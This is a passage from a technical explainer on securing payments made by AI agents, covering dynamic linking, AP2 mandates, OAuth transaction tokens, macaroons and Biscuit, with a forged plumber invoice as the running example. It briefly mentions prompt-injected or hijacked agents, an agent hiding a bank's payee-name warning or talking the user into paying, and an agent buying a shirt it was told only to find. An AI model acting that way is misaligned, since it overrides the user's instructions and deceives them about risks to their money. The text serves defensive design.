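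The breakdown by type of fraud is more useful for judging dynamic linking, because the attack it most directly prevents is a fraudster modifying the payer's order. In the second half of 2024, this attack made up only about 1% of credit-transfer fraud by value. The data begin in 2022, after banks had adopted the rule, so they don't show how common the attack was before.

Most of the remaining fraud got past the rule because fraudsters deceived the person approving the payment. Payments that fraudsters manipulated payers into making rose from 65% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2023 to 74% in 2024, or roughly €1.85 billion. SCA can work as designed in these cases, because the right user approves the right amount to the account shown on the screen. Users bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud, compared with 38% for card fraud. EBA (2025) attributes the high share for transfers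 mainly to these scams.

The altered Alder invoice is a fraud of this kind. If the user approves a payment to the attacker's account, the resulting code is tied to the €240 amount and to the attacker as payee.

### Checking the payee's name

Since 9 October 2025, most payment providers in the euro area have had to check the payee's name before a credit transfer. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which replies that they match, nearly match or don't match. If the attacker's account belongs to a J. Smith, the payer's bank warns the user that the account isn't Alder's. The EBA and ECB expect the check to help contain fraud, but their 2024 figures predate the requirement and so can't show how well it works.

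The user can ignore the warning and pay. An agent could also hide the result or talk the user into paying, so the bank should always show the warning in its own app rather than only returning it to the agent. A fraudster who has opened an account under a name like "Alder Plumbing Services" might get a near match or even a full one.

The EU is replacing PSD2. On 27 November 2025, the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation, and PSD2's rules continue until the new regulation starts to apply. Under the agreement, banks would have to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. That refund wouldn't cover the Alder invoice, where the fraudster poses as a plumber.

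### Approving a limit in advance

Dynamic linking requires the payer to be available for each payment and the amount to be known. Under the recurring-payment exemption, the payer doesn't have to be available each time, but the amount must still be known. The UK's variable recurring payments remove both requirements. The user authenticates once and approves a set of limits, and a payment company can then order payments of different amounts within them. The UK's competition authority first required the largest banks to support this for moving money between a customer's own accounts, and regulators and industry have since worked on extending it to payments to businesses.

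The consent can set an end date and a maximum for each payment and for each period, such as a week or a month. Suppose a user allows an agent £250 per payment and £500 per month for household repairs. The agent could pay two £240 bills in a month, but the bank would refuse a third because it would bring the total to £720. The bank enforces both limits, so a hijacked agent cannot exceed them by miscounting.

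The limit allows more spending than it appears to, because the count restarts each period. If the period is a calendar month, the agent could spend £480 on 31 January and another £480 on 1 February. Someone who wants to lose no more than £500 in any 30 days would have to set a lower monthly limit or ask for a rolling one.

The bank has no reason to ask about a bill that falls within the limits. Specifying the payee's account in the consent helps protect against the altered invoice, because the user can confirm Alder's account once, before the attacker has sent anything. A limit for "repairs" that doesn't specify the payee would let the agent pay the attacker.

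### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 supporting firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 gives shops and payment companies signed evidence of what an agent may buy. The first version covered purchases made while the user was present and used the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate", which still appear in older articles. The current version, 0.2, replaces those names and adds purchases made while the user is absent.

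Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, as it announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported in April 2026 that a FIDO working group will draw on AP2 and a similar framework from Mastercard.

AP2 splits a purchase into two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and the merchant checks it. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and the payer's side checks it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the following steps when the user is present:

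1. The agent assembles an order. The merchant signs the checkout, a description of the goods and the price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary program code controls, with no language model involved.
3. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the user, authenticates them, and signs both mandates after they consent. Each mandate contains a hash of the merchant's checkout, so neither works with a different order.
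4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, typically a digital wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token. The card network may check it as well.
5. The agent sends this token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts.

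The merchant can verify that the user approved these goods at this price. The credential provider and the network can verify the amount, the payee and the card, but by default they see only a hash of the shopping list. The payer's bank gets this evidence if it acts as the credential provider or if the network passes it on. None of them receives the conversation in which the user told the agent what to do.

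In step 3, the trusted surface may sign with a credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, has given the user. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent may sign with its own key and vouch for the user's consent. This is simpler to set up, but if the user later denies approving a purchase, the evidence comes from a company that may be to blame for the purchase.

When the user won't be there, the trusted surface asks them to approve limits instead of a finished order. The result is a pair of "open" mandates, which the agent later completes:

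| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves | The finished order and its price | Limits on what the agent may buy and pay |
| The final mandates carry the signature of | The user or the agent's provider | The agent |
| The merchant and the payer's side check | The signature and the match with the checkout | The same, plus the user's limits and the signature on them |

An open Payment Mandate for the plumbing job might contain these fields:

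```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR",
     "min": 24000, "max": 24000},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
     "allowed": [{"id": "alder-001", "name": "Alder Plumbing",
                  "website": "https://alder.example"}]},
    {"type": "payment.reference",
     "conditional_transaction_id": "A4wG4B..."}
  ],
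  "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "QpSy...", "y": "37HL..."}},
  "exp": 1797076800
}
```

The amounts are in cents. The `payment.reference` entry ties this mandate to its open Checkout Mandate, and `cnf` holds the agent's public key, so nobody else can use the mandate if it leaks. Other constraints can limit the number of payments, the total budget or the dates. A merchant or wallet that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed, and can then ask the user to approve the order directly.

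The user knows the quote was €240, so they could sign this mandate before the invoice arrives and wouldn't have to be woken for approval. A demand for €2,400 would fail the amount check, and a checkout from another merchant would fail the payee check. If an attacker altered Alder's checkout, Alder's signature would no longer be valid. This protects against the false invoice better than dynamic linking does, but it works only if Alder issues signed checkouts, and a plumber who emails a PDF does not. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also describes cards as the starting point, with real-time bank transfers on the roadmap.

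The AP2 documentation assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection in today's agents, and it treats every language model as a possible attacker. Program code must therefore do all the checking. A hijacked agent could still choose a poor product, but AP2 relies on the limits to cap the damage.

A weakness of that cap is that AP2 relies on the agent's own software to stop the agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. The agent must not present the mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, and this rule must be enforced in a part of the software that the language model cannot reach. Wallets, networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A cautious wallet would keep its own record, as the bank must with a RAR token.

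The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the amount range in whole cents, but the example that follows sets a maximum of `100.50` dollars. A wallet that interpreted this figure as cents would refuse any payment over about one dollar. Interpreting `24000` as euros instead of cents would raise the plumber's limit a hundredfold.

In Europe, a mandate signed with the user present could also serve as the dynamically linked code, since it contains the amount and the payee. An open mandate with a price range fits Article 5 less well, because the final amount isn't set when the user approves. Unless an exemption applies or the payment falls outside the rule, the bank would need a new approval once the price is set.

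### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

AP2's designers intend the mandates and receipts as evidence in disputes. An adjudicator can recompute the hashes, check the signatures and establish what the user and each company saw. The specification leaves the dispute process to others.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that this evidence doesn't settle the hardest cases. Wagman imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the user, the agent's provider, a merchant, the platform that ranked the offers or the payment company, and Wagman finds no rule that determines which of them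 bears it.

Aashis Luitel describes a different problem in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer records a valid order, the agent's provider records the instruction and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

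AP2 would prevent the simplest version of this, because a merchant that enforced it would refuse an agent with no mandate. But if the user had signed an open mandate for shirts last week and it hadn't expired, the agent could use it. The records would then show an approved purchase, which would help the retailer rather than the user.

The protocol's critics want more from it than its documentation promises. One stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish who is liable, and the documentation describes a card network comparing the signed Checkout Mandate with the details of a complaint. This comparison can resolve a dispute over whether the user approved a $199 pair of shoes, but not the holiday dispute, because the user never wrote "near the beach" into a constraint.

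European law doesn't clearly fill the gap. PSD2 makes banks refund payments the user didn't authorise, but a purchase within a signed mandate would be hard to call unauthorised. The EBA and ECB do note that lawyers no longer assume a payment was authorised just because someone authenticated it, which leaves the user some room to argue that the purchase wasn't authorised.

EMVCo, the body that manages the technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework that would let card companies see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, but Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved.

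For now, a provider can avoid much of the problem by having the user approve each purchase, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear because an agent that always asks is little more than a faster checkout button, and wants liability rules in place before it does. One option is to charge the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they made businesses without chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards.

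For the false Alder invoice, that would often be the bank, if it paid J. Smith without checking the name. If the bank warned that the name was wrong and the agent hid the warning, it would be the agent's provider. If the user saw the warning and approved the payment anyway, the case is much harder, particularly if the agent had told them not to worry.

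## Carrying the approved request through a chain of services

After the user approves the €240 payment to Alder, the agent sends the order to the bank's gateway, the server that receives outside requests. The gateway checks the access token and passes the order to internal services. A large bank might need ten of them to check the balance, screen for fraud, update the ledger and send the transfer. If each service accepts whatever the previous one sends, a fraud-screening service could send the ledger an order for €2,400, and the ledger would have nothing to check that amount against.

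*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) lists several ways an internal service can go wrong, including tampered software from a supplier, a malicious insider and an ordinary defect. An attacker inside one service could start payments nobody ordered, impersonate another customer, change an amount or steal access tokens.

If the bank forwarded the agent's access token to all ten services so that each could read the approved details, an attacker who broke into the least protected one could steal the token and use it at the gateway. Tulshibagwale and colleagues propose a separate transaction token, a signed JWT that describes one request, lasts for minutes at most and works only inside the bank.

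### From the gateway to the ledger

A transaction token is valid in one trust domain, a group of systems that share security rules. Each trust domain has one transaction token service, which signs the tokens. For the Alder payment, the steps are:

1. The agent sends its order with the per-action token. The gateway checks the token and compares the order with the approved details.
2. The gateway sends the access token to the transaction token service, using OAuth's standard procedure for exchanging one token for another. It adds the purpose of the request and the payment details. The two systems authenticate each other, so that the gateway doesn't hand the access token to an impostor.
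3. The transaction token service validates the access token, decides whether the gateway may have a transaction token for this purpose, and signs one.
4. The gateway calls the first internal service and puts the transaction token in a header named `Txn-Token`.
5. That service checks the signature, the trust domain and the expiry time. If it calls another service, it forwards the token unchanged.
6. The last service sends the transfer, and the result travels back to the gateway, which answers the agent.

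The body of the transaction token might read:

```json
{
  "iat": 1796468520,
  "exp": 1796468700,
  "aud": "bank.example",
  "txn": "97c1e4d2-5b0f-4a53-9f0e-2d1c8a7b6e10",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "scope": "payment.execute",
  "req_wl": "gateway.bank.example",
  "rctx": {
    "req_ip": "203.0.113.24",
    "authn": "fpt"
  },
  "tctx": {
    "action": "initiate",
    "amount": "240.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
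    "creditor_iban": "DE02120300000000202051",
    "approval": "payment-58213"
  }
}
```

This token lasts 180 seconds, and `aud` names the trust domain. The other fields, which JWT specifications call claims, have these meanings:

| Claim | Meaning | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `txn` | A unique identifier for this request | Yes |
| `sub` | The user or system on whose behalf the services act | Yes |
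| `scope` | The purpose of the request, as narrowly as possible | Yes |
| `req_wl` | The internal service that asked for the token | Yes |
| `rctx` | The circumstances, here the caller's internet address and a fingerprint login | Recommended |
| `tctx` | The details that must stay the same along the chain | Recommended |

The bank can use different scope names internally, but the transaction token must not permit more than the access token did. If the transaction token service can't determine the access token's scope, it must refuse the request. This could be a problem with RAR, because the Alder access token may contain payment details but no scope. Tulshibagwale and colleagues don't define a conversion, so the bank needs its own rule mapping an approved `payment_initiation` object to `payment.execute`.

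### How the ledger detects a changed amount

Suppose an attacker controls the fraud-screening service and wants the ledger to pay €2,400. If the attacker changes only the order, the ledger finds €2,400 in the order and €240 in `tctx`, and rejects the order. If the attacker changes the token as well, the signature check fails. The attacker could ask the transaction token service for a replacement token, but a replacement may only keep or narrow the permitted actions. The bank can also bar the fraud-screening service from requesting tokens.

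The ledger has to make the comparison itself. The draft requires each service to check the signature, trust domain and expiry time, but leaves the service to decide whether the token authorizes the action. It is safer for the ledger to take the amount and account from `tctx` and ignore those in the order, because then a programmer can't forget to compare them.

The ledger must also refuse a payment if the token is missing or has no amount. A token can lack an amount even when there is no attack. *OAuth Transaction Tokens Best Current Practice* (Raut, 2026) advises token services to add `tctx` only when a service explicitly requests it, and to issue the token anyway if they can't add it, for example because of a formatting error. This keeps a website running, but would be dangerous if the ledger treated a missing amount as no limit.

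Services can also miss new limits, because they must ignore claims they don't understand, the opposite of RAR's rule for unknown fields. If the bank introduced a claim that restricted payments to weekdays, a service with older software would ignore it and pay on Sunday.

A repeated order is harder to detect, because the second copy matches the token exactly. The ledger can store each `txn` value until the token expires and refuse any it has seen before. This may not work if the bank runs several copies of the ledger service that don't share a record. The check also misses a repeat that comes from the agent, because the gateway gets a token with a new `txn` value for each order. The example therefore includes the approval's identifier, `payment-58213`, in `tctx`.

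### What a valid transaction token leaves open

A transaction token helps an uncompromised service detect a compromised one earlier in the chain, but it can't stop an attacker who controls the ledger from misusing it. An attacker who obtained the token service's signing key could forge a token for any customer and amount, so the bank has to protect that service especially well. The bank may run several copies of the token service for reliability, but they must act as one service.

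The gateway is another weak point, because it supplies the payment details in step 2. If an attacker controlled it and reported €2,400, a token service that copied that figure would sign it. The token service can instead read the amount from the access token, which the authorization server signed after the user's approval. This doesn't work when the agent holds an ordinary `payments:write` token, which contains no amount.

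Any service that handles the transaction token could present it to any other service in the trust domain until the token expires. For example, the notification service, which only needs to tell the user about the payment, could send it to the ledger. The draft forbids services from using transaction tokens to prove their own identity, so the ledger should authenticate its caller separately and refuse payment orders from the notification service.

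Software faults can attach a valid token to the wrong request. For example, a service that handles many customers at once could send one customer's token with another's request if it keeps their tokens in shared memory. Raut calls this the most severe risk in passing tokens along, because the request may succeed without a visible error. Services should store each token with its own request, delete it afterwards, and test for mix-ups under heavy load.

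Like a RAR object, a correct transaction token doesn't show that the payment was sensible or that the user wanted it. If the user approved the attacker's account number, all ten services would protect that number from changes.

A bank may also issue transaction tokens for months before it enforces them. Raut recommends starting in a "shadow mode", in which services log invalid tokens but let the requests proceed. In the next stage, services require a token but don't verify its signature, so they would accept a forged one. Services reject invalid tokens only in the last stage. This order prevents outages during the rollout, but someone assessing the bank should ask which stage the ledger has reached.

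### Payments that wait overnight

A transaction token should last only as long as the request needs. Raut recommends less than five minutes, although the sample token from Tulshibagwale and colleagues lasts six minutes. He advises organisations to measure how long requests take and set the lifetime somewhat above the 99th percentile. If 99% of payments finish within 40 seconds, for example, the bank might choose 60 seconds. A service that receives an expired token should report the failure instead of automatically fetching a new one, since the delay may indicate a fault.

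This doesn't work for a payment that the fraud team holds overnight. The draft forbids replacing an expired token, so a service would have to keep replacing the token before it expired. With a three-minute lifetime, an eight-hour wait would take 160 replacements, and the draft recommends limiting the number of replacements that extend a token's lifetime.

IETF slides record a decision to leave batch processing out of the base specification. Raut proposes a batch token for such cases, a long-lived voucher that can be exchanged for a transaction token but can't authorize a call itself:

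1. Before the transaction token expires, the fraud service exchanges it for a batch token. The batch token might last from 24 hours to seven days.
2. The fraud service stores the batch token with the waiting payment.
3. In the morning, a worker service takes up the payment and sends the batch token to the transaction token service.
4. The transaction token service checks that this worker may resume this kind of job, and issues a new short-lived transaction token with the original details.

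The worker could instead request a new transaction token with a statement it signed itself, which the base draft allows for scheduled jobs. But the token service would then rely on the worker's description of the payment, and a compromised worker could describe a different one. The batch token preserves the payment details from the evening before.

The user may have cancelled the payment during the night, so Raut recommends that step 4 recheck anything that may have changed, such as the user's consent. He also recommends a maximum total lifetime, so that repeated exchanges can't extend a job indefinitely.

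### Recording which agents took part

The base draft has no standard field for an agent's identity. In the Alder token, `sub` names the user and `req_wl` names the gateway, so the ledger can't tell whether a person or an agent placed the order. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, adds two claims. Suppose the order comes from the user's invoice agent and the bank then uses an agent of its own to choose a payment route. The additional part of the token might read:

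```json
{
  "act": {"sub": "invoice-agent"},
  "agentic_ctx": {
    "current_actor": "bank-routing-agent",
    "originator": "invoice-agent",
    "chain_metadata": {
      "hop_count": 2,
      "min_assurance_level": "low"
    }
  }
}
```

If the access token has an `act` claim, the token service copies it and never changes it. An agent acting on its own behalf usually has no `act` claim, but `originator` still identifies it. When the bank's agent takes over, it requests a replacement token, and the token service updates `current_actor` and raises `hop_count` by one. The token service can also refuse a replacement above a set number of hops, which stops agents from calling one another in an endless loop.

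The optional `min_assurance_level` is the lowest trust rating of any agent in the chain. If the bank rates its own agent "high" and the user's agent "low", the level stays "low" after the bank's agent takes over. Otherwise, an outside agent could gain trust by sending its request through an internal one, which Raut calls identity laundering. The ratings must come from a verified source, such as the bank's register of agents, not from the agents themselves.

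The ledger could use these claims to require a manual check when a low-rated agent orders a large payment. But if an internal agent forwards its old token instead of requesting a replacement, the count will be too low and the rating may be too high. The claims also identify the agents but don't show whether hidden text influenced them.

Raut's proposal no longer fully matches the base draft. It relies on a procedure for replacing tokens, but draft 11 has only security rules for replacements. It also relies on a comma-separated list of services in `req_wl`, which draft 11 defines as the service that requested the token, leaving each organisation to decide how to record the chain. Raut also describes removing internal details when a transaction token leaves the trust domain, but the base draft prohibits services outside the domain from accepting the token.

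### When a request leaves the bank

Suppose the bank uses an outside company to screen payments for fraud. The transaction token isn't valid there, and it could reveal how the bank's systems work. Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell (2026), in *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining*, describe a way to send only the necessary information:

1. An internal service gives the transaction token to the bank's authorization server and names the screening company's authorization server as the destination.
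2. The bank's server removes internal details and signs a grant, a short-lived JWT addressed to the company's server.
3. The internal service presents the grant to the company's server, which accepts it once and returns an access token.
4. The internal service calls the screening system with that access token.

The grant should last no more than 300 seconds, and preferably 60 or less. Its contents differ from those of the transaction token:

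| Information in the transaction token | What the screening company receives |
|---|---|
| The user's internal identifier | An identifier that the two companies have agreed on |
| The request's `txn` value | The same value, so that both can trace the request |
| The caller's internet address | The address, if the company needs it |
| Internal network addresses and the chain of services | Nothing |
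| The amount and payee in `tctx` | Whatever the companies agree, since the profile has no specific rule |

The last row matters for payments because a screening company can hardly judge a payment without its amount. The profile doesn't yet support RAR details, though Fletcher and colleagues say a later version may.

The profile's rule for scopes also needs work. The grant may contain only scopes that appear in both the transaction token and the request for the grant. In the profile's example, a mail service has a transaction token for `mail-delivery` and requests a grant for `spam.rating.read`. A server that compared those strings literally would find no match and issue no scope. The two companies would need a rule that delivering mail includes checking it for spam.

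If the screening company passes the request to a third company, the same procedure repeats. Each company trusts only its direct partner, so the third company would have to take the screening company's word for what the bank had authorized, with no signature from the bank to check.

### Adopted drafts and individual proposals

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft's title doesn't always show how much support it has. Raut's *Best Current Practice* sounds official but is an individual proposal. The file name is a better guide, because names of the OAuth working group's adopted drafts begin with `draft-ietf-oauth`, while those of individual drafts usually include an author's name. In June 2026, the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* listed 16 adopted drafts in progress and 46 related documents. DeCock cites one count of more than 70 individual proposals by August.

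Adopted drafts go to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which decides whether to approve them as standards. The documents above had reached these stages by late November 2026:

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Transaction tokens | Adopted; not yet with the IESG |
| Identity chaining, on which the cross-domain profile builds | Adopted; approved by the IESG and awaiting publication |
| Agent claims | Individual proposal, with an expiry date of 23 November 2026 |
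| Cross-domain profile for transaction tokens | Individual proposal, expires 7 January 2027 |
| Deployment advice | Individual proposal, expires 21 January 2027 |

The working group's last call for comments on transaction tokens ended on 10 April, according to IETF (2026). The group has since reached consensus on the text and aims to submit it to the IESG in December 2026, but someone still has to write the accompanying report. The identity-chaining document by Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026) is further along and is with the editors who prepare IETF standards for publication.

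Keycloak, an open-source login server, and Tokenetes already implement transaction tokens, according to slides listed by the IETF. *Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) matches each binding section of the two adopted drafts to code in another open-source project. Raut bases his advice on production systems with hundreds of internal services, but does not report how many altered or repeated requests the tokens caught.

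## Giving a helper agent a narrower permission

Suppose the main agent asks a helper agent that specialises in reading documents to compare the invoice with the quote. The helper needs to read mail from Alder Plumbing for about ten minutes. Passing on the main agent's `mail:read` token would expose the whole mailbox, including password-reset messages, perhaps for an hour.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways to give someone else limited access. The main agent could fetch the emails itself and pass on only their text. It could ask the mail provider's authorization server for a token with fewer permissions. Or it could derive such a token from its own, which engineers call attenuation.

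If the helper needs only two known emails, the simplest choice is for the main agent to pass on their text, because the helper then needs no token. This works less well if the helper has to search years of mail for the quote, since every search would have to go through the main agent.

### Asking the authorization server for a smaller token

The main agent can get a token for the helper through OAuth Token Exchange, the same procedure that a bank's gateway uses to get a transaction token. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) proposes strict rules for exchanges between agents. The new token must not have a broader scope than the old one or expire later. It must work only with the helper's cryptographic key, still name the user, and record the helper as the party acting.

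The mail provider issues every token itself, so it can track them. Kumar recommends that the authorization server be able to revoke everything derived from one approval. But to limit the helper to one sender's mail, the provider must also offer a permission that narrow. If its narrowest scope is `mail:read`, the exchange can shorten the token's lifetime to ten minutes, but the helper can still read the whole mailbox.

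Each further delegation needs another request to the authorization server. For example, the helper would have to make one if it passed a scanned page to a third agent. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents, calls this a structural limit of OAuth, where only the authorization server can narrow a scope.

### How a macaroon works

A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow by adding restrictions, called caveats, without contacting anyone. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short signature. Anyone with the key can recompute the signature, but nobody can derive the key from the signature.

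The mail provider keeps a secret key, K. It gives the main agent a macaroon that consists of an identifier, `mailbox-4821`, and a first signature, s0. The main agent then adds three caveats for the helper:

```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  "mailbox-4821")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = read")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "sender = accounts@alder.example")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 2026-12-05T11:00:00Z")
```

The holder of a signature s adds a caveat c by computing s′ = HMAC(s, c), so each signature is the key for the next one. The helper receives the identifier, the three caveats and s3, but not s0, s1 or s2.

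When the helper requests an email, the provider uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the four lines and compares the result with s3. It then checks every caveat against the request. The helper could try to change its macaroon in several ways:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the time limit | The shorter macaroon needs the signature s2. The helper has only s3 and cannot work back to s2. |
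| Change the sender to the user's bank | The helper needs s1 to compute a matching signature, and doesn't have it. |
| Add a later time limit | The signature is valid, but the earlier limit still applies. |
| Add a caveat for emails that mention invoice 1042 | This works, and the helper can pass the narrower macaroon to another agent. |

The main agent keeps s0, so it can prepare a different macaroon for each helper. Ordinary program code should store s0, because a helper that obtained s0 could leave out all three caveats. The cloud company Fly.io, in *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, advises services to reject any macaroon without caveats, since such a macaroon restricts nothing.

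Computing an HMAC is fast. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds on a server of the time, compared with 458 microseconds for a signature with RSA, an older public-key method. López-Alt's *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013) formally defines macaroon security and analyses several constructions.

The cryptography protects the caveats from tampering, but the mail provider still has to apply them correctly. If it takes the sender from the email's "From" line, which an attacker may be able to forge, the helper can still open a false invoice. The helper can also report a match where there is none. The macaroon keeps the helper out of the rest of the mailbox, but it doesn't prevent a payment based on a wrong comparison.

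### Requiring approval through a third-party caveat

The mail provider can check the time and the sender by itself. A third-party caveat covers a condition that some other service has to confirm, such as the user's approval. The main agent could add one to the helper's macaroon as follows:

1. The main agent chooses a random key, R.
2. It encrypts R together with the condition "user-4821 approves", so that only an approval service can read them. Fly.io calls this encrypted message a ticket.
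3. It encrypts R again, this time with s3 as the key. The mail provider can recompute s3 and so recover R.
4. It adds both encrypted messages as a fourth caveat and computes s4. The helper now receives s4 instead of s3, so it can't recover R.
5. The helper sends the ticket to the approval service, which asks the user.
6. If the user agrees, the approval service creates a second macaroon, called a discharge. Its identifier is the ticket and its first signature is HMAC(R, ticket).
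7. The helper sends both macaroons to the mail provider, which recovers R and checks both chains.

Before step 7, the helper's software combines the discharge's signature with the main macaroon's, so that a fraudulent service that received the discharge could not use it with a different macaroon.

The mail provider never contacts the approval service. Fly.io demonstrated this with a Slack bot that issues discharges. Fly.io's platform accepts them even though the platform has no Slack-specific code.

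Because the main agent chose R in this example, it could create the discharge without asking the user. A caveat it adds can restrain the helper but not the main agent. For payments, the bank would have to add the caveat before giving the agent a macaroon.

The approval service can also add caveats to the discharge. It could show the user "€240.00 to Alder Plumbing" with the account number, then add the amount and account as caveats. The bank would then refuse any other amount or account. As with a RAR token, it would still need its own record to prevent a second payment.

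### Checking a token without a shared secret

A service needs the secret key K to check a macaroon, and anyone with K can also create macaroons. This suits a mail provider that checks its own tokens. If another company's service needed to check them, the provider would have to share K or answer a query about each token.

Biscuit, a token format described in Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), avoids this by using public-key signatures. A Biscuit is a list of signed blocks:

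1. The mail provider signs the first block with its private root key. The block contains a new public key, and the token carries the matching private key.
2. The main agent writes its restrictions in a second block and signs it with the private key from the token. This block contains another new public key.
3. The main agent gives the helper both blocks and the newest private key, but not the one that signed the second block.

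Anyone with the provider's public root key can check the whole list. The helper can add a third block but can't rewrite the second, because it lacks the key that signed that block.

Blocks contain statements in Datalog, a language for facts and logical rules. The following example uses the syntax in Biscuit's documentation:

```text
// Block 1, signed by the mail provider
user("user-4821");

// Block 2, added by the main agent
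check if operation("read");
check if sender("accounts@alder.example");
check if time($time), $time < 2026-12-05T11:00:00Z;
```

The mail provider supplies the facts about each request, such as its time and the email's sender. The request succeeds only if every check passes.

The main agent can also seal the Biscuit before handing it over. According to Biscuit's documentation, sealing replaces the private key in the token with a signature, so nobody can add another block. The helper could still give the sealed token to another agent, but couldn't narrow the token's permissions first. Sealing is a poor choice if the helper has to delegate part of its work.

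The two formats differ in several ways:

| | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | Services that hold the secret key, or ask a service that does | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| Size | The caveats plus one signature, at most 32 bytes with SHA-256 | The blocks plus, with the common Ed25519 method, about 96 bytes each for a signature and public key |
| Restrictions | Any text that the service can interpret | Datalog facts, rules and checks |
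| Revocation | By identifier, which also cancels every macaroon derived from it | By block, so the issuer can cancel the helper's token and keep the main agent's |

At those sizes, three added blocks would add nearly 300 bytes of cryptographic data to the Biscuit. Biscuit's documentation describes the tokens as small enough for a browser cookie, which usually holds about 4 KB. Clever Cloud chose Datalog because a macaroon's caveat is only a string of bytes, so each service has to invent its own way to write and test one. Datalog can also express roles and hierarchies, but someone has to write those rules correctly.

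### Macaroons in use at Fly.io

Fly.io replaced its OAuth tokens with macaroons because the old tokens gave too much access. After about two years, it reported in *Operationalizing Macaroons* that customers could narrow their own tokens but mostly didn't. Fly.io's engineers used the feature far more.

For example, code that runs a customer's application needs a long-lived token. Fly.io adds a caveat that ties this token to one machine, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere. An intruder who takes over a physical server gets only the tokens that the server has used.

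Fly.io has thousands of servers and doesn't want each of them to be able to create tokens, so it keeps the secret keys in a separate service of about 5,000 lines of code, which checks signatures for the rest of the platform. Other servers cache the results. Once a server has confirmed one macaroon, it can check any narrower version by continuing the HMAC chain, and more than 98% of checks need no call to the separate service. At the time of the report, the token system had gone more than a year without an incident that required engineers to step in.

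Fly.io's experience shows that a company can run macaroons reliably at scale. It is weaker evidence about agents, because engineers who knew the system narrowed the tokens.

### Capability tokens for agents

In security research, a capability is a token that carries permission to act, rather than only an identity. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) builds a macaroon system for groups of agents and compares it with token exchange. Adding a restriction to a short macaroon took about 0.01 milliseconds, while creating an exchanged token took 0.30 milliseconds. In a simulated chain of up to 25 agents, token exchange roughly doubled the delegation delay because every step required a request to the central server.

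Avoiding token exchange saves little time compared with how long the language model takes to run. Over ten runs of a complete task, the average time was 10.8 seconds, about 10 of which were spent on the language model. If each exchange took 40 milliseconds, five delegations would add 0.2 seconds. Speed alone is a weak reason to abandon token exchange for the Alder task, though it could matter in a system with hundreds of short delegations.

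The macaroon and the exchanged token were also similar in size, at 2.1 KB and 2.2 KB after ten restrictions. Veski and colleagues also tested a token with public-key signatures, which reached 23.6 KB. That design wraps each token inside the next and encodes it again, whereas Biscuit places its blocks side by side, so the result doesn't apply to Biscuit.

CAPMAS also chooses the first set of permissions from the user's request. A small language model compares the request with descriptions of the available operations and selects up to ten. On a test set with 1,217 operations, the selection included everything the task needed in 90.9% of cases. About three-quarters of the permissions it granted were unnecessary, so it was still useful for agents to narrow them. Lowering the limit to three operations reduced the number of unnecessary permissions, but the selection was complete in only 67.7% of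 cases.

Several IETF drafts try to bring attenuation into OAuth itself. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, uses signed JWTs and the RAR format. The helper's token might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iat": 1796467800,
  "exp": 1796468400,
  "del_depth": 1,
  "del_max_depth": 2,
  "par_hash": "x7JqR2...",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
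      "tools": {
        "search_mail": {
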